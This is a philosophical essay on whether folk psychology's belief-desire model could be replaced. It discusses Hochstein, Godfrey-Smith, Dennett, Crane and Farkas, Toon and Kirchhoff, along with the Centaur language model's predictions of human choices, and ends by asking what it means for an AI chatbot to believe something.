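Churchland complained that folk psychology does not explain sleep or mental illness. Hochstein replies that scientists often don't use phenomenological models for explanations of that sort. Stich argued in 1983 that folk psychology is too unreliable for science because it fails when people apply it to members of societies very unlike their own. Hochstein answers that phenomenological models normally work only within limits. A model of how speakers form the past tense might work perfectly for healthy speakers but be useless for those with a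 brain injury. If limits were grounds for elimination, scientists would have to throw out every phenomenological model they have. This seems right, but engineers usually know roughly where a model's limits are, and Hochstein does not say where folk psychology's are.

Churchland's argument from history is harder to answer. People once predicted the wind by attributing wishes to it and no longer need to, so they may not need wishes to predict one another either. Hochstein answers that mechanistic models aren't enough for prediction, because knowing how a part works inside a system often isn't enough to predict how the whole will behave in new surroundings. He cites David Marr's view that the neuroscience of vision stalled in the 1960s and 1970s until researchers began to ask what information the cells carried, for instance about the edges of objects. Scientists also rarely drop a useful model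 merely because a more complicated one describes what exists more accurately. They still draw light as rays and treat electric current as a continuous flow.

In *Intentional Models as Essential Scientific Tools*, Hochstein (2013) extends the argument beyond psychology. Virologists sometimes write that HIV "wants" to resist a drug. The philosopher Bryce Huebner objects that a virus is a packet of genetic material in a protein coat and cannot want anything. Hochstein thinks biologists should ask whether the description is useful and postpone the metaphysics. He compares such descriptions with a statistical model by Alan Stocker and Eero Simoncelli, which predicts how fast a moving pattern will seem to move. It treats the viewer as combining a noisy measurement with an expectation that things move slowly, so faint patterns, which give noisier measurements, look slower. Scientists can use the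 model without knowing what in the visual system does the combining.

The example from vision supports less than Hochstein wants. A cell's carrying information about an edge is very different from Petra's believing that the new job is in Leeds. He quotes Dennett's remark that having information is as much an intentional notion as having a belief, but vision scientists could keep the notion of information and drop belief and desire. Godfrey-Smith would object that Hochstein has picked one weak construal and treated it as the nature of the model, although a court that asks whether a man fired out of fear wants to know more than how he tends to behave.

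Calling a model phenomenological also doesn't settle what is inside its target. Hodgkin and Huxley used a fourth power to fit a curve for the potassium current. Biologists later found that a potassium channel has four similar parts, each with its own voltage sensor, which matches the exponent rather well. Beliefs might likewise turn out to correspond to something inside people, or they might turn out not to exist, as caloric did.

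Hochstein calls intentional models essential, but his evidence is that scientists cannot currently do certain jobs without them. Navigators out of sight of land needed the sun and stars in 1850, but no longer do. Hochstein's evidence shows only that the first condition does not hold yet. To show that it never will, he would need a reason why every rival must remain hard to use. He has part of one, since a complete model of a brain would be far too unwieldy for the neighbour to use. But a rival could instead be another phenomenological model, and a machine could run it.

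### Keeping some parts and dropping others

Scientists can also use parts of the belief-desire model without keeping the whole. Godfrey-Smith describes cognitive science as starting from the everyday model and "mining" it for features to build into later ones. His example is Kim Sterelny's work on how desire evolved. Sterelny asks why any animals came to represent goals, when many seem to manage with simple drives, such as a thirst that sets them moving. To ask this, he needs only the contrast between states that register how things are and states that set what the animal is after, and he can ignore everything else that people associate with wanting something.

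The same could happen to belief. A new model might replace separate propositions with something more holistic, drop the assumption that every belief is available to every mental process, and no longer use logic and probability theory to describe how people reason. It might still distinguish information from goals. Godfrey-Smith thinks that asking whether such a model vindicates or undermines folk psychology is a badly posed question, because a model is not itself a claim, and because the new model resembles the old one in some ways and not in others. Whether scientists keep using the word "belief" will depend partly on whether they want to stress the continuity.

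He is convincing about the verdict on the whole model, but we can still ask whether scientists have kept each part. Even a thermostat has a reading and a setting, so if scientists kept only the contrast between information and goals, it would be misleading to tell Petra's colleagues that science had upheld their talk of what she wants. Physicists kept the arithmetic for calculating the temperature of mixed water and dropped the caloric fluid, and once we have said that, there is no further question about whether caloric was vindicated. The retirement conditions therefore apply to parts of a model as well as to whole models, and a court may rely on a part that scientists have no use for.

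### Prediction, and a machine that predicts choices

Folk psychology now has a rival at prediction, of a kind that Hochstein did not consider. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They made the model, Centaur, by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on records of people's choices in psychological experiments. The records, a collection called Psych-101, cover 160 experiments, about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices, all written out in English. In many of the tasks, people choose repeatedly between gambling machines whose pay-offs they have to learn.

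Centaur was tested on the tenth of participants held back from its training. The measure is the negative log-likelihood, −log(p) averaged over choices, where p is the probability a model gave to the choice a person made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and psychologists' own formal models, each designed for a particular kind of task, 0.56. These averages correspond to probabilities of about 0.64 for Centaur (e^−0.44) and 0.57 for the psychologists' models (e^−0.56). Centaur did better than the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. It also did well when the story around a task changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and when a gambling task had three machines instead of two.

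Folk psychology was not one of the models in this comparison, though one of the tests comes close to including it. In a study of four economic games, participants predicted the moves of other people and of an artificial player. Centaur, put in the participants' place, was right about the people 64 per cent of the time and about the artificial player 35 per cent of the time, which is similar to how the human participants did. Centaur therefore imitates human interpreters well, but the result gives no sign that it interprets people better than they do. A system trained to choose as people choose may well copy their mistakes about one another.

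Predicting the next choice is also easier than it sounds. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) describes a gambling task with two machines, one of which pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. The payout rates swap after 50 rounds. A formula that repeats the player's last choice will be right on most rounds, because players mostly repeat themselves. If the formula plays alone, it never changes machine. When Namazova and colleagues left Centaur to play alone, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed machine either. Binz and colleagues had run Centaur alone on a different gambling task and found that it explored and scored much as people do. Namazova and colleagues tried that task too, but Centaur did not reproduce how people's choices change with the number of rounds left.

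This matters for the comparison with the neighbour, who seldom has a record of somebody's last fifty choices. To predict what the woman will do this afternoon if the trains stop running, he has to reason from what she knows and wants. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, give a reason to doubt that Centaur does anything similar. They replaced the instructions for four tasks with an instruction to answer "J" every time. The people in the records had followed the original instructions, so a system that followed the new one would have predicted their choices badly. Centaur still predicted them better than the psychologists' models did on all four tasks. It also outperformed those models on two of the four when Liu and Ding removed everything but the sequence of past choices. Centaur did best with the original instructions, so it makes some use of them, but much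 of its success seems to come from patterns in the choices themselves.

Other critics say that Centaur explains nothing. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that a model can predict well without explaining anything, and that Centaur behaves very unlike a person when given absurd instructions. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that the group's tests found its short-term memory and reaction times to be considerably different from people's. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call it a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. They suspect that the same method would fit data no human could produce, such as memories that grow easier to recall over time. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, report that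 other language models came close to Centaur on one well-known task without any training on it, once they were given a description of how the task works. They conclude that a model's matching human behaviour is not evidence that it produces that behaviour the way people do.

All this may be true without counting against Centaur as a predictor. On Hochstein's view, the belief-desire model does not describe mechanisms either. The absurd instructions are a more serious problem because they show that Centaur's predictions fail when circumstances change.

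Centaur is most useful for scientists' own purposes. Binz and colleagues used it to improve an explanation of how people choose between two products using four experts' ratings. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, had suggested that people count the good ratings and consult the best expert only to break a tie. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, and in all of them people had sided with the better expert against the majority. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of the two strategies. Anybody can understand this mixture, and it did about as well as Centaur. On a measure that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the first rule scored 181.7, the mixture 71.7 and Centaur 72.5. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a system called GeCCo that goes further, using a language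 model to write such readable models as computer code, and reports that these matched or beat Centaur.

Predictors of this kind will improve. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces a successor to the training data, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. But individuals remain hard to predict. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports a study which found that "digital twins", AI stand-ins for particular people, do not yet reproduce those people's views. This matters to the neighbour, who cares about one particular woman. He would also have to tell any such system about her situation before it could help, and he would probably begin with what she knows and what she is hoping for. The first condition does not currently hold for everyday prediction. It could eventually hold for some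 tasks, such as forecasting which cars will turn left, where cameras can supply the record and no one needs to know what the drivers think.

### Explanation, and actions the model misses

The philosopher Peter Carruthers challenges the model's explanation of action, which seems to be its strongest area. In *Explaining Our Actions*, Carruthers (2025) argues that the standard account of action by beliefs and desires is only partly valid. On his view, whole classes of action fall outside it, and people fail to notice because they so easily make up reasons afterwards.

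In *Illusions of Intentionality* (2025), Carruthers describes somebody who stumbles into the kitchen each morning, grinds beans and makes coffee. Asked why, she says she wanted coffee and knew she had to grind the beans first. That was true when she was forming the habit. Now, Carruthers says, the sight of the kitchen sets off the sequence, and she has no goal in mind, conscious or unconscious. People usually notice a habit only when it misfires, as when somebody goes into the bathroom for nail scissors on a gloomy afternoon, switches on the light, and finds himself brushing his teeth.

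Fast skills are another case. A tennis serve at 125 miles an hour takes half a second to reach a receiver 90 feet away, behind the baseline. What reaches the eye takes almost that long to become conscious. A separate, faster visual system guides the stroke, so the player has largely committed himself before he consciously sees the ball. He will still say he saw it coming to his backhand and decided to hit across the court. *Habits, Skills, and Know-How* (2025), a chapter of the book, extends the point to many acts of speech. Similarly, a hiker who runs from a bear may say he wanted to get to safety, when his fear had directly produced the urge to run, with no goal involved.

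The coffee case is less clear than the others. The woman buys beans when she runs out, and she would presumably stop if she found a note saying that the grinder was broken. Psychologists test for habits in animals by making a reward worthless and seeing whether the animal keeps working for it. If the woman knows that she must not drink anything before a blood test and grinds the beans anyway, Carruthers is right about that morning. If she remembers and walks past the grinder, her wants were playing some part. On ordinary mornings her behaviour is the same either way, so "she wants coffee" predicts it perfectly but may still be false as an explanation. It doesn't help that she would be content with that explanation, because Parker's standard is whether people achieve their purpose, and somebody who wants to know why she acted and accepts a false answer has not achieved it.

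For these actions the first condition probably does hold, because a better explanation is readily available. People already say "I did it without thinking", "force of habit" and "I panicked", and Carruthers's man in the bathroom could understand what had happened without any neuroscience. People would have to give up the assumption that a reason lies behind nearly everything they do. The belief-desire model would then apply to fewer actions, perhaps far fewer, but nothing would replace it where it works.

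Carruthers says in *Pleasure and Desire* that the standard model gets much right about decisions but overlooks pleasure. When the woman considers going out without her umbrella, she imagines the soaking, and systems in her brain respond with some displeasure, which becomes part of how she represents that option. A desire, for Carruthers, is a representation with pleasure built into it. It comes in degrees, and it can misrepresent how good the thing is for her. He concludes that desires are not propositional attitudes. He is mining the model in the way Godfrey-Smith describes, since he keeps decisions and intentions, rebuilds desire, and leaves habits and panics to other models. Petra's colleagues could accept all of this and still explain her refusal by what she feared and wanted.

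### People who fit themselves to the model

When people predict or explain someone's behavior, they are trying to fit a model to that person. In a 2007 paper on what she calls the regulative dimension of folk psychology, the philosopher Victoria McGeer argues that much of the fit arises because people learn to think and act in ways that make sense in terms of beliefs and desires, and hold one another to this.

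Suppose Sam tells Ruth that he wants to repay her and believes he can do it by Friday. Ruth expects him to put some money aside, and to tell her if he can't repay her in time. If he buys a guitar on Thursday, she will revise her view of him, as a biologist would revise a hypothesis about beetles, but she will also ask him what he was thinking. Sam knows this, so he stays out of the guitar shop, and Ruth's prediction comes true partly because they both treat it as something he has to live up to. Similarly, a spectator at a chess game can predict that a bishop will stay on squares of one colour without knowing anything about the players' brains, because the players keep to the rules.

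If McGeer is right, people are a little like the mousetraps Churchland contrasted them with. When Sam says one thing and does another, Ruth may reasonably decide that the fault is Sam's.

A better predictor could not take over this job. If an app correctly gave Ruth a 90 per cent chance that Sam would not pay, she could use it to decide whether to lend him money again, but it would give Sam nothing to live up to and no way of answering for himself. A rival would have to be a different set of terms in which people could commit themselves, ask for reasons and offer excuses. Neuroscience does not supply one, and even if it did, Ruth could not switch unless Sam and most of the people they know switched too. Of the purposes considered here, this is the one for which folk psychology looks hardest to replace.

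McGeer's view does not explain everything the model can do. No one has taught a cat to live up to its beliefs, yet its owner can predict that it will run to the kitchen because it thinks she is opening a tin. The model must therefore fit some creatures that do not try to conform to it. Regulation also does not guarantee that the model's elements are real. If teachers sorted pupils into the choleric and the phlegmatic and treated them accordingly, some pupils would probably come to behave as their labels predict, even though they had no humours.

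People could instead stop needing the model for its purpose, at least in some areas. Since 1974, New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries regardless of fault. To get help with her medical bills, a cyclist knocked down by a turning car does not have to show what the driver believed or intended. A criminal court may still need to establish that, and the cyclist may well want to know it herself.

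## What an idealized model of belief says about what exists

Navigators treat the stars as points on a sphere around the Earth, though they know the sphere does not exist. Similarly, people could have good reasons to keep the belief-desire model even if nobody has beliefs. But an idealized model can also contain things that exist, as the ideal gas model contains molecules.

An ideal gas is an imaginary gas whose molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. Its pressure P, volume V and temperature T obey a simple law:

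*PV = nRT*

Here n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27 degrees Celsius in a one-litre flask, the law gives a pressure of 24.6 atmospheres. A gauge on a real flask would show about 22. If the same gas fills 25 litres, the law is accurate to within about half a per cent, because the molecules are so far apart that their size and their attraction to one another hardly matter.

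No real gas is an ideal gas, but real gases do have pressure and temperature. The word "belief" could be like "ideal gas" and apply only to imagined agents. A man who thinks his neighbour expects rain would then be treating her as a kind of agent that she is not. Or "belief" could be like "pressure", in which case she really does have beliefs, although they fit his model imperfectly.

### What belief ascriptions idealize

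The imagined agent in a psychological profile differs from real people in at least four ways:

| The imagined agent | A real case |
|---|---|
| Has consistent beliefs | A man thinks he never forgets a birthday, and remembers missing his sister's three years running |
| Draws the inferences that follow | A woman knows that the shop shuts on Mondays and that today is Monday, and sets off for the shop |
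| Has beliefs with sharp contents | A dog expects the postman, but nothing settles whether it expects a postman, a man in uniform or a rattle at the gate |
| Has beliefs that act as separate causes | Clouseau may have no separate states for what he knows about the hotel and the train |

Physicists can relax the assumptions of the ideal gas and still be describing a gas. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals gave the molecules a size and a weak attraction to one another, and his equation predicts a pressure of about 22.1 atmospheres for the flask. How far can we relax the assumptions about belief and still recognise it as belief?

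We can let an agent have some contradictory beliefs, provided that they guide him on different occasions. A man might believe that his memory is good when he boasts about it at parties, and that it is poor when he apologises to his sister on the phone. But if he believed both that his train leaves at noon and that it does not, and both beliefs were active whenever he looked at his watch, we would have no reason to expect him to hurry or to stroll.

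Interpreters already relax the second assumption. The rules of chess settle whether White can force a win, but nobody expects a person who knows the rules to know the answer. Interpreters still have to expect believers to draw some inferences. If somebody says it is pouring but leaves her washing out, goes out in sandals and is astonished to get wet, we doubt that she believes it. The contents of beliefs can likewise be left imprecise, but only up to a point, because a belief that fits every possible behaviour equally well is useless to an interpreter.

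The assumption of separate causes is apparently the only one of the four that we can drop completely. If Egan is right about what ordinary people assume, the neighbour can still say that the woman expects rain, no matter how her brain stores the information, though some court verdicts depend on the assumption.

So "belief" doesn't just mean "state of a perfectly rational agent", which makes it look more like "pressure". But van der Waals could calculate how much each correction changes the predicted pressure, whereas nobody can say how inconsistent the man with the birthdays is, or how much that should change a prediction about him.

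### Dennett: beliefs as real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defends a position between saying that beliefs exist, as viruses do, and saying that they don't, like banshees. Philosophers usually assume that one of the two must be right. Dennett compares a belief to a centre of gravity. Nobody could find a chair's centre of gravity by taking the chair apart, but it helps us predict when the chair will tip over. One of his critics replied that centres of gravity are obviously useful fictions, and another that they are obviously real. Dennett thinks they deserve to be taken seriously because they help to describe real forces. He contrasts them with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is equally well defined but useless.

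Dennett holds that we find beliefs by taking the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The predictions succeed because there is a pattern in what people do. To explain when a pattern is real, he uses pictures made of 900 dots. A computer program prints ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, to make five black bars, but it spoils some of the dots at random. Describing such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits (ones and zeros). Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

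If nine dots are wrong, listing them takes about 90 bits, plus a few more for the instruction to print bars. If a quarter are wrong, a list of all 225 would be longer than the dot-by-dot description, but the most efficient code still needs only about 730 bits. Once half are wrong, no code is shorter than the dot-by-dot description, and the bars have disappeared. A pattern can therefore be real even though many of the data don't fit it. The neighbour's profile of the woman may be a simple description of this kind, which leaves out her lapses as noise. Dennett sees the same trade-off between simplicity and accuracy in science, where engineers accept the small errors of Newton's mechanics because Einstein's is harder to use.

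His other main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, somebody could arrange the cells into a machine that plays chess, though it might need about ten trillion of them. An observer who knew which arrangements stood for which moves could predict the next move by working out White's best option, without calculating what trillions of cells do over hundreds of thousands of steps. She would sometimes be wrong, because the machine might play badly or stray cells might break it.

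Fodor expected the pattern of belief to be clearer inside the brain, as sentences in an inner code, with noise added afterwards. Dennett's program made its bars this way, by adding noise to a clean pattern. But Dennett also made bars by scattering dots most thickly around five lines, with no edges, then picking small windows at random and recolouring all the dots in each window to match the majority. After many rounds, the bars had fairly sharp edges. He and Churchland suspect that language has a similar effect on belief. A speaker has to choose between "it will rain" and "it won't", and her words make a complicated state look more definite than it is. If so, the sharp content of her belief comes mostly from her words and not from anything stored in her head.

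Dennett thinks a belief can be a mere pattern and still cause things. His example is a sign reading "Free Lunch" in a restaurant window. The sign would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what passers-by take it to mean would affect the crowd more than changing the colour of the letters. He thinks this is all it takes for their beliefs to make a causal difference.

Dennett also accepts that two interpreters could find different patterns in the same person. In his example, Brown and Jones each have a scheme for predicting Ella's behavior, and the schemes do about equally well over the years. Their predictions sometimes conflict, occasionally about whether she will kill herself, and each attributes his own failures to noise. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which scheme describes her real beliefs. Donald Davidson had compared such schemes to Fahrenheit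 and Celsius. Dennett objects that Brown and Jones make different predictions, while the two scales only report the same temperature in different units.

Folk psychology's success in the compression test is good evidence that something in people's behaviour makes it work. Dennett points out that people have got rich by selling astrology, but not by betting on it. But the test doesn't show that "belief" refers to the pattern in behaviour. The navigators' sphere describes a real pattern in the stars' movements very compactly, yet the sphere doesn't exist. Somebody who thinks that "belief" means an inner state that produces the pattern can accept everything Dennett says about dots and still deny that there are beliefs.

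### Crane and Farkas: models of a less orderly mind

Tim Crane and Katalin Farkas, in *Mental fact and mental fiction*, think that Dennett's approach suits only part of the mind. They separate conscious episodes, such as a headache or the thought that one would like to move abroad, from standing states, which a person has even when asleep. They use the words "belief" and "desire" only for standing states. We are directly aware of conscious episodes and have no reason to doubt that they are real, but we only suppose that standing states exist in order to explain what people think and do.

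Behind a person's standing states, they argue, is something real that they call her Worldview, her whole unconscious orientation towards the world. It is the basis of all her dispositions to think, want, feel and act in particular ways, and it is often too messy to fit a sentence like "she wants to leave". When we ascribe a belief or a desire, we simplify it, as an astronomer does who treats a planet as if its mass were spread evenly. The planet is real, but nothing has its mass spread like that. (Crane had proposed treating propositional attitudes as models in an earlier paper, *The Mental States of Persons and their Brains*.)

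Crane and Farkas's main example is Maja, a doctor in a country whose politics and hospitals are getting worse. Her friends Sofia and Ali are about to emigrate. Ali thinks Maja wants to stay, although she is dissatisfied with much of her life. Sofia thinks Maja wants to leave but is too anxious about uprooting her family to do so. Maja has been looking at foreign job advertisements, which she put down to idle curiosity, and she felt a little envious when she heard that her friends were leaving. Crane and Farkas deny that one of the two friends must be right. Each has a model of Maja's Worldview that leaves much out, and both models may explain and predict some of what she does.

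Then Sofia and Ali ask Maja whether she wants to live abroad. She thinks it over and concludes that she does. Her reflection also changes the mind she is describing, since some of her preferences grow stronger and she will remember her conclusion. Her model of herself can still be bad. Perhaps she has always been too impressed by Sofia's choices, and someone who did not attribute the desire to her would predict her behavior better.

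Some standing states are clearer. Maja believes that she is called Maja, and nearly everything she is disposed to do fits that belief. But people sometimes fail to act on even simple beliefs. Suppose a hotel moves a guest from the first floor to the seventh mid-stay. He knows where his new room is, but still presses the button for the first floor. Crane and Farkas are willing to say either that he has no state that exactly fits the profile of a belief, or that human beliefs allow for such slips.

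They consider themselves fictionalists only in the minimal sense that they think many useful ascriptions are literally false. They prefer to call their view "modelism". A novelist may depart from the truth to make a better story, but a modeller does so only because the target is too complicated or too little known. If Maja described her own wishes to make a gripping story, she would probably deceive herself.

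They are less clear about what makes an ascription true. They say that many ascriptions are false, but also that we can say somebody has a desire as long as we can offer a plausible model of her. If a plausible model were enough to make the ascription true, Maja would both want to leave and want to stay, without being conflicted, merely because her friends had different models of her. The second remark is better read as being about when an ascription is useful enough to make.

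The examples also fit the comparison with gases rather well. The air in a closed cupboard has a definite temperature, but the air in a room with an open window and a lit stove does not, because it is hot at one end and cold at the other. For some purposes, we can still say that the room is about 20 degrees. Maja's belief about her name is like the temperature in the cupboard, and her desire to emigrate is like the temperature of the room. On this reading, some beliefs and desires are as real as temperatures, and we go wrong only if we expect every ascription to match an equally definite state.

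### Toon: inner states as a metaphor

Adam Toon, who criticised Giere's account of representation, goes further in *Fictionalism and intentionality*. He begins from Sellars's story about Jones, who teaches his neighbours a theory of inner episodes. In Toon's version, Jones teaches them a metaphor. He suggests treating people as if they had inside them notebooks of what they remember and shopping lists of what they want, but he adds that no such things exist.

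When we say that money troubles are a heavy burden on George, we pretend that he is carrying a load, and in doing so we say something true, for example that his account is overdrawn and that he lies awake at night. Toon thinks "Tom believes the train to Exeter departs at 12.03" works the same way. We pretend that Tom has an inner notebook with the time written in it, but we really assert that he behaves accordingly. He hurries to the platform at 12.02, and says "12.03" if somebody asks him. If he strolled to the waiting room instead, the assertion would be false.

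Toon therefore accepts Dennett's real patterns and says that in this sense people do have mental states. He denies only that people have inner representations. He can also allow that a dog knows where it lives. The dog cannot read out its address, but treating it as if it had a note of the address helps us find it when it is lost.

Critics argue that this view undermines itself, because anyone who treats talk of beliefs as a fiction has to imagine or make-believe something, and imagining is a mental state. They call this objection cognitive collapse. Eliminativists face a similar objection, that nobody can assert anything without believing it. Churchland replies that this assumes the account of assertion he rejects. Toon does not think he can borrow this reply, because his own account of mental talk relies on pretending. He also cannot just say that imagining is one more pattern of behaviour.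 That would be circular, because he would be using pretence to explain talk about imagining while relying on imagining to explain pretence.

Toon answers that pretending requires no particular mental state. An actor playing the inspector in *An Inspector Calls* at the end of a long tour may be wondering who will pick up his children, and may even believe some of his lines, but he is still pretending to be the inspector. Toon takes pretence to be a public activity that follows rules, like putting on a play, and he thinks people could pretend before they had any idea of inner states. Words likewise get their meaning from the social rules for using them, not from thoughts behind them.

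This answers the charge of contradiction but leaves much unexplained. A parrot that repeats the inspector's lines is not pretending to be anybody. We would naturally say that the actor means to play a part and the parrot does not, but Toon has to describe the difference by the rules that apply to the actor, or by behaviour he can identify without mentioning pretence. He admits that he has no theory of pretence or of meaning, and concludes that his view is incomplete but coherent. Crane and Farkas avoid the problem more easily, since they think that conscious acts of ascribing beliefs are real. *Ontology After Folk Psychology; or, Why Eliminativists Should Be Mental Fictionalists* takes another approach, counting a sentence about the mind as true roughly if it follows from the folk-psychological fiction.

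Toon treats notebooks on a desk as real and notebooks in the head as a fiction, and he draws on Hans Vaihinger to explain why. Vaihinger, an early fictionalist, distinguished assumptions that are merely false, such as the absence of friction, from "real fictions", which do not make sense. His example of a real fiction was an atom that has no size and yet exerts forces. Toon argues that ordinary representations, such as maps and sentences, represent things through social conventions, which could not apply to anything inside a head. He concludes that inner representations are real fictions, although they may still be useful, as point masses are in physics. He allows that scientists may one day give "representation" a technical sense that avoids this difficulty, but doubts that what they found would count as beliefs.

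This argument depends on the claim that everyday talk about belief is about something like a notebook. If Egan is right that most people have no opinion about how the mind stores beliefs, it is odd to say that they even pretend to have one. The book in which Toon develops his view describes the inner world as a story we cannot avoid telling. *Mental fictionalism and the dangers of Cartesian apologia* objects that people talked about what we call mental states long before they had a concept of the mind, and in many places that had no such concept, so the metaphor does not look inevitable.

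If "Tom believes the train leaves at 12.03" reports a pattern that includes his running, it is also not obvious how the report can explain why he ran. Toon could borrow Dennett's answer about the restaurant sign and say that we can use the pattern to work out what Tom would have done if the clock had shown 11.30. That explains his running in a sense, but it does not identify anything in Tom that caused him to run.

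### Kirchhoff: idealizations about the brain

In *The Idealized Mind* (2025), Michael Kirchhoff writes mainly about scientists' models of the brain. He argues that all models of neural representation and computation are idealized, and that nothing in the brain literally matches them. On his view, brains do not compute and neurons do not send messages, just as there are no ideal gases. For example, neuroscientists often treat a spike train as the signal that one neuron sends to others. Kirchhoff describes a spike train as an average firing rate, which an experimenter works out by repeating a stimulus many times. Only the scientist receives that average, since no neuron does.

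Kirchhoff's most detailed example is how the visual system finds edges. Vision scientists model this with a function called the Laplacian of a Gaussian, which blurs an image slightly to remove speckle and then picks out where the brightness changes sharply. In his *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, he points out that the function applies to a perfectly smooth and noise-free image and involves sums over an infinite area, which neurons cannot carry out. He argues that neuroscientists who use the function should not conclude that neurons compute it, just as physicists who use the ideal gas law do not conclude that the molecules in a real gas have no effect on one another.

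Kirchhoff nevertheless calls himself a scientific realist, because he thinks some parts of a model can represent the target even if its idealized parts represent nothing. In *Author's Reply to Zoe Drayson* he explains this with the Hardy-Weinberg model. The one-locus model of the beetles becomes this model if all the beetles are equally fit and nothing else disturbs the frequencies, so the share of A never changes. Biologists use this as a baseline, and look for a cause when a real frequency changes. The model assumes an infinite population, but Kirchhoff denies that it falsely describes real populations as infinite, because he thinks an idealization is neither true nor false of its target. Drayson takes him to be rejecting the widely held view that scientific claims are true or false, but he replies that his point applies only to the idealized parts.

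This separates Kirchhoff from fictionalists, who usually hold that the claims in question are literally false but worth keeping. According to Penguin's description of *The Idealized Mind*, he thinks realism, fictionalism and eliminativism are all mistaken approaches to neural representation. He also doesn't give representations the same standing as the ideal gas. In a reply to a reader's comment on his introduction to the book, he agrees that idealization works differently in physics. Physicists know what friction is, and know what they are leaving out when they set it to zero. Neuroscientists who call a pattern of firing a representation often start with a correlation between the firing and some feature of the world, then add a meaning. Kirchhoff says that without the idealization, no representation of any kind remains. He says only that such constructs *might* be useful, and that they mislead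 anyone who attributes them to the brain.

Sprevak (2013), in *Fictionalism about Neural Representations*, had raised a related doubt about whether representations that are only fictions can provide the explanations cognitive science needs. This doubt doesn't apply to the ideal gas model, because we can trace its success to real molecules that are small and far apart. Anyone defending neural representations in the same way has to say what in the brain explains their success.

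Egan replies to Kirchhoff with the example of a pocket calculator, which adds 53 and 47 because its circuits are organised so that states we read as 53 and 47 lead to a state we read as 100. She asks what more it would need to do to literally add. Kirchhoff answers that a system can be interpretable as computing something without really computing it, but he does not say what such a system lacks, and he says it matters little to him whether calculators compute.

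Egan has the stronger argument here. Kirchhoff accepts that no physical computer can compute the exact edge-finding function either, yet photo-editing software finds edges by computing an approximation to it. Concluding that neurons compute nothing because they do not compute the exact function is like concluding that carbon dioxide has no pressure because it is not an ideal gas. Kirchhoff's warning about meaning is harder to answer, because being close to a correlation is not the same as being close to having a meaning.

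Even if Kirchhoff is right about neurons, it doesn't follow that nobody has beliefs. His argument is a problem only for those who think a psychological profile describes representations in the brain, and Dennett, for one, does not.

### How the four answers fit Godfrey-Smith's account

Physicists learned that real gases have a pressure and that real molecules take up space by putting gauges on flasks and studying molecules. They could not have learned either fact from the equation PV = nRT alone. The belief-desire model likewise does not show which of its elements have counterparts in people, and Godfrey-Smith's view that folk psychology is a model does not show this either. He can therefore accept much of each answer, as long as nobody presents it as something folk psychology itself requires.

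Crane and Farkas are closest to Godfrey-Smith. They too distinguish a tidy model from the untidy person it describes, and they expect people to use different models of the same mind. They add a distinction between conscious episodes and standing states, which Godfrey-Smith could accept or reject without changing his account. Dennett's patterns amount to a fairly weak construal, on which the model captures regularities in what people do. Godfrey-Smith could grant that those patterns are real, but he would object to the claim that a belief is never more than such a pattern, and to Hochstein's similar claim.

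Toon's view is harder to reconcile with Godfrey-Smith's. Toon thinks that when we ascribe a belief, we assert a definite range of facts about behaviour, whereas Godfrey-Smith thinks many ascriptions have no definite truth conditions. Toon also holds that a strong construal of everyday belief does not make sense, while Godfrey-Smith regards it as an option that might turn out true or false. Kirchhoff complains that scientists slide from a model to claims about its target, and Godfrey-Smith could almost have made the same complaint. But Kirchhoff's conclusion that the brain contains no representations needs evidence about brains, and someone could hold the model view and reject that conclusion.

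Dennett and Toon could agree about everything Tom does and still disagree about what "believes" means, so observing more behaviour will not settle all of this. How speakers respond to a challenge may be better evidence, as with Stoljar's example of the time. Someone who says that the clouds are angry will readily admit that this is a figure of speech. Most people would probably not say the same about Tom and the 12.03, though Toon could reply that the metaphor is so familiar that they no longer notice it.

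## What it means to say that an AI system believes something

Most people would insist that Tom really believes his train leaves at 12.03, but they may be less sure that a chatbot giving the same time believes it. Godfrey-Smith extends the belief-desire model from people to animals, nations and political factions, but his 2005 paper does not extend it to computers. Applying his distinctions to AI systems therefore goes beyond the paper.

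A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a neural network that engineers train first to predict the next word of a text and then to give answers that people rate highly. (This is a different sense of "model" from Godfrey-Smith's.) Training sets the network's weights, which stay the same between conversations. The network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, change with every word.

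### Four questions in one remark

Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot to plan a Monday of sightseeing, and it sends her to a museum that is closed on Mondays. "It thinks the museum is open," she says. What this means depends first on the target, which is whatever "it" refers to. The network may have learned the wrong hours from old web pages, in which case it will mislead anybody who asks, and an engineer could correct the mistake by retraining it. Or the network may usually get the hours right, but Ruth pasted an out-of-date leaflet into this one conversation. She could then correct the mistake by starting again without the leaflet. Or she may have asked the chatbot to play a tour guide in 1985, when the museum did open on Mondays. In that case the answer is not a mistake, and the belief, if there is one, belongs to the character.

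In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) switch freely between discussing the network and discussing the chatbot, but they think questions about what a system represents are primarily about the network, while questions about what it does are about the chatbot. They suggest that a language model's weights would store standing beliefs and its activations would carry passing thoughts.

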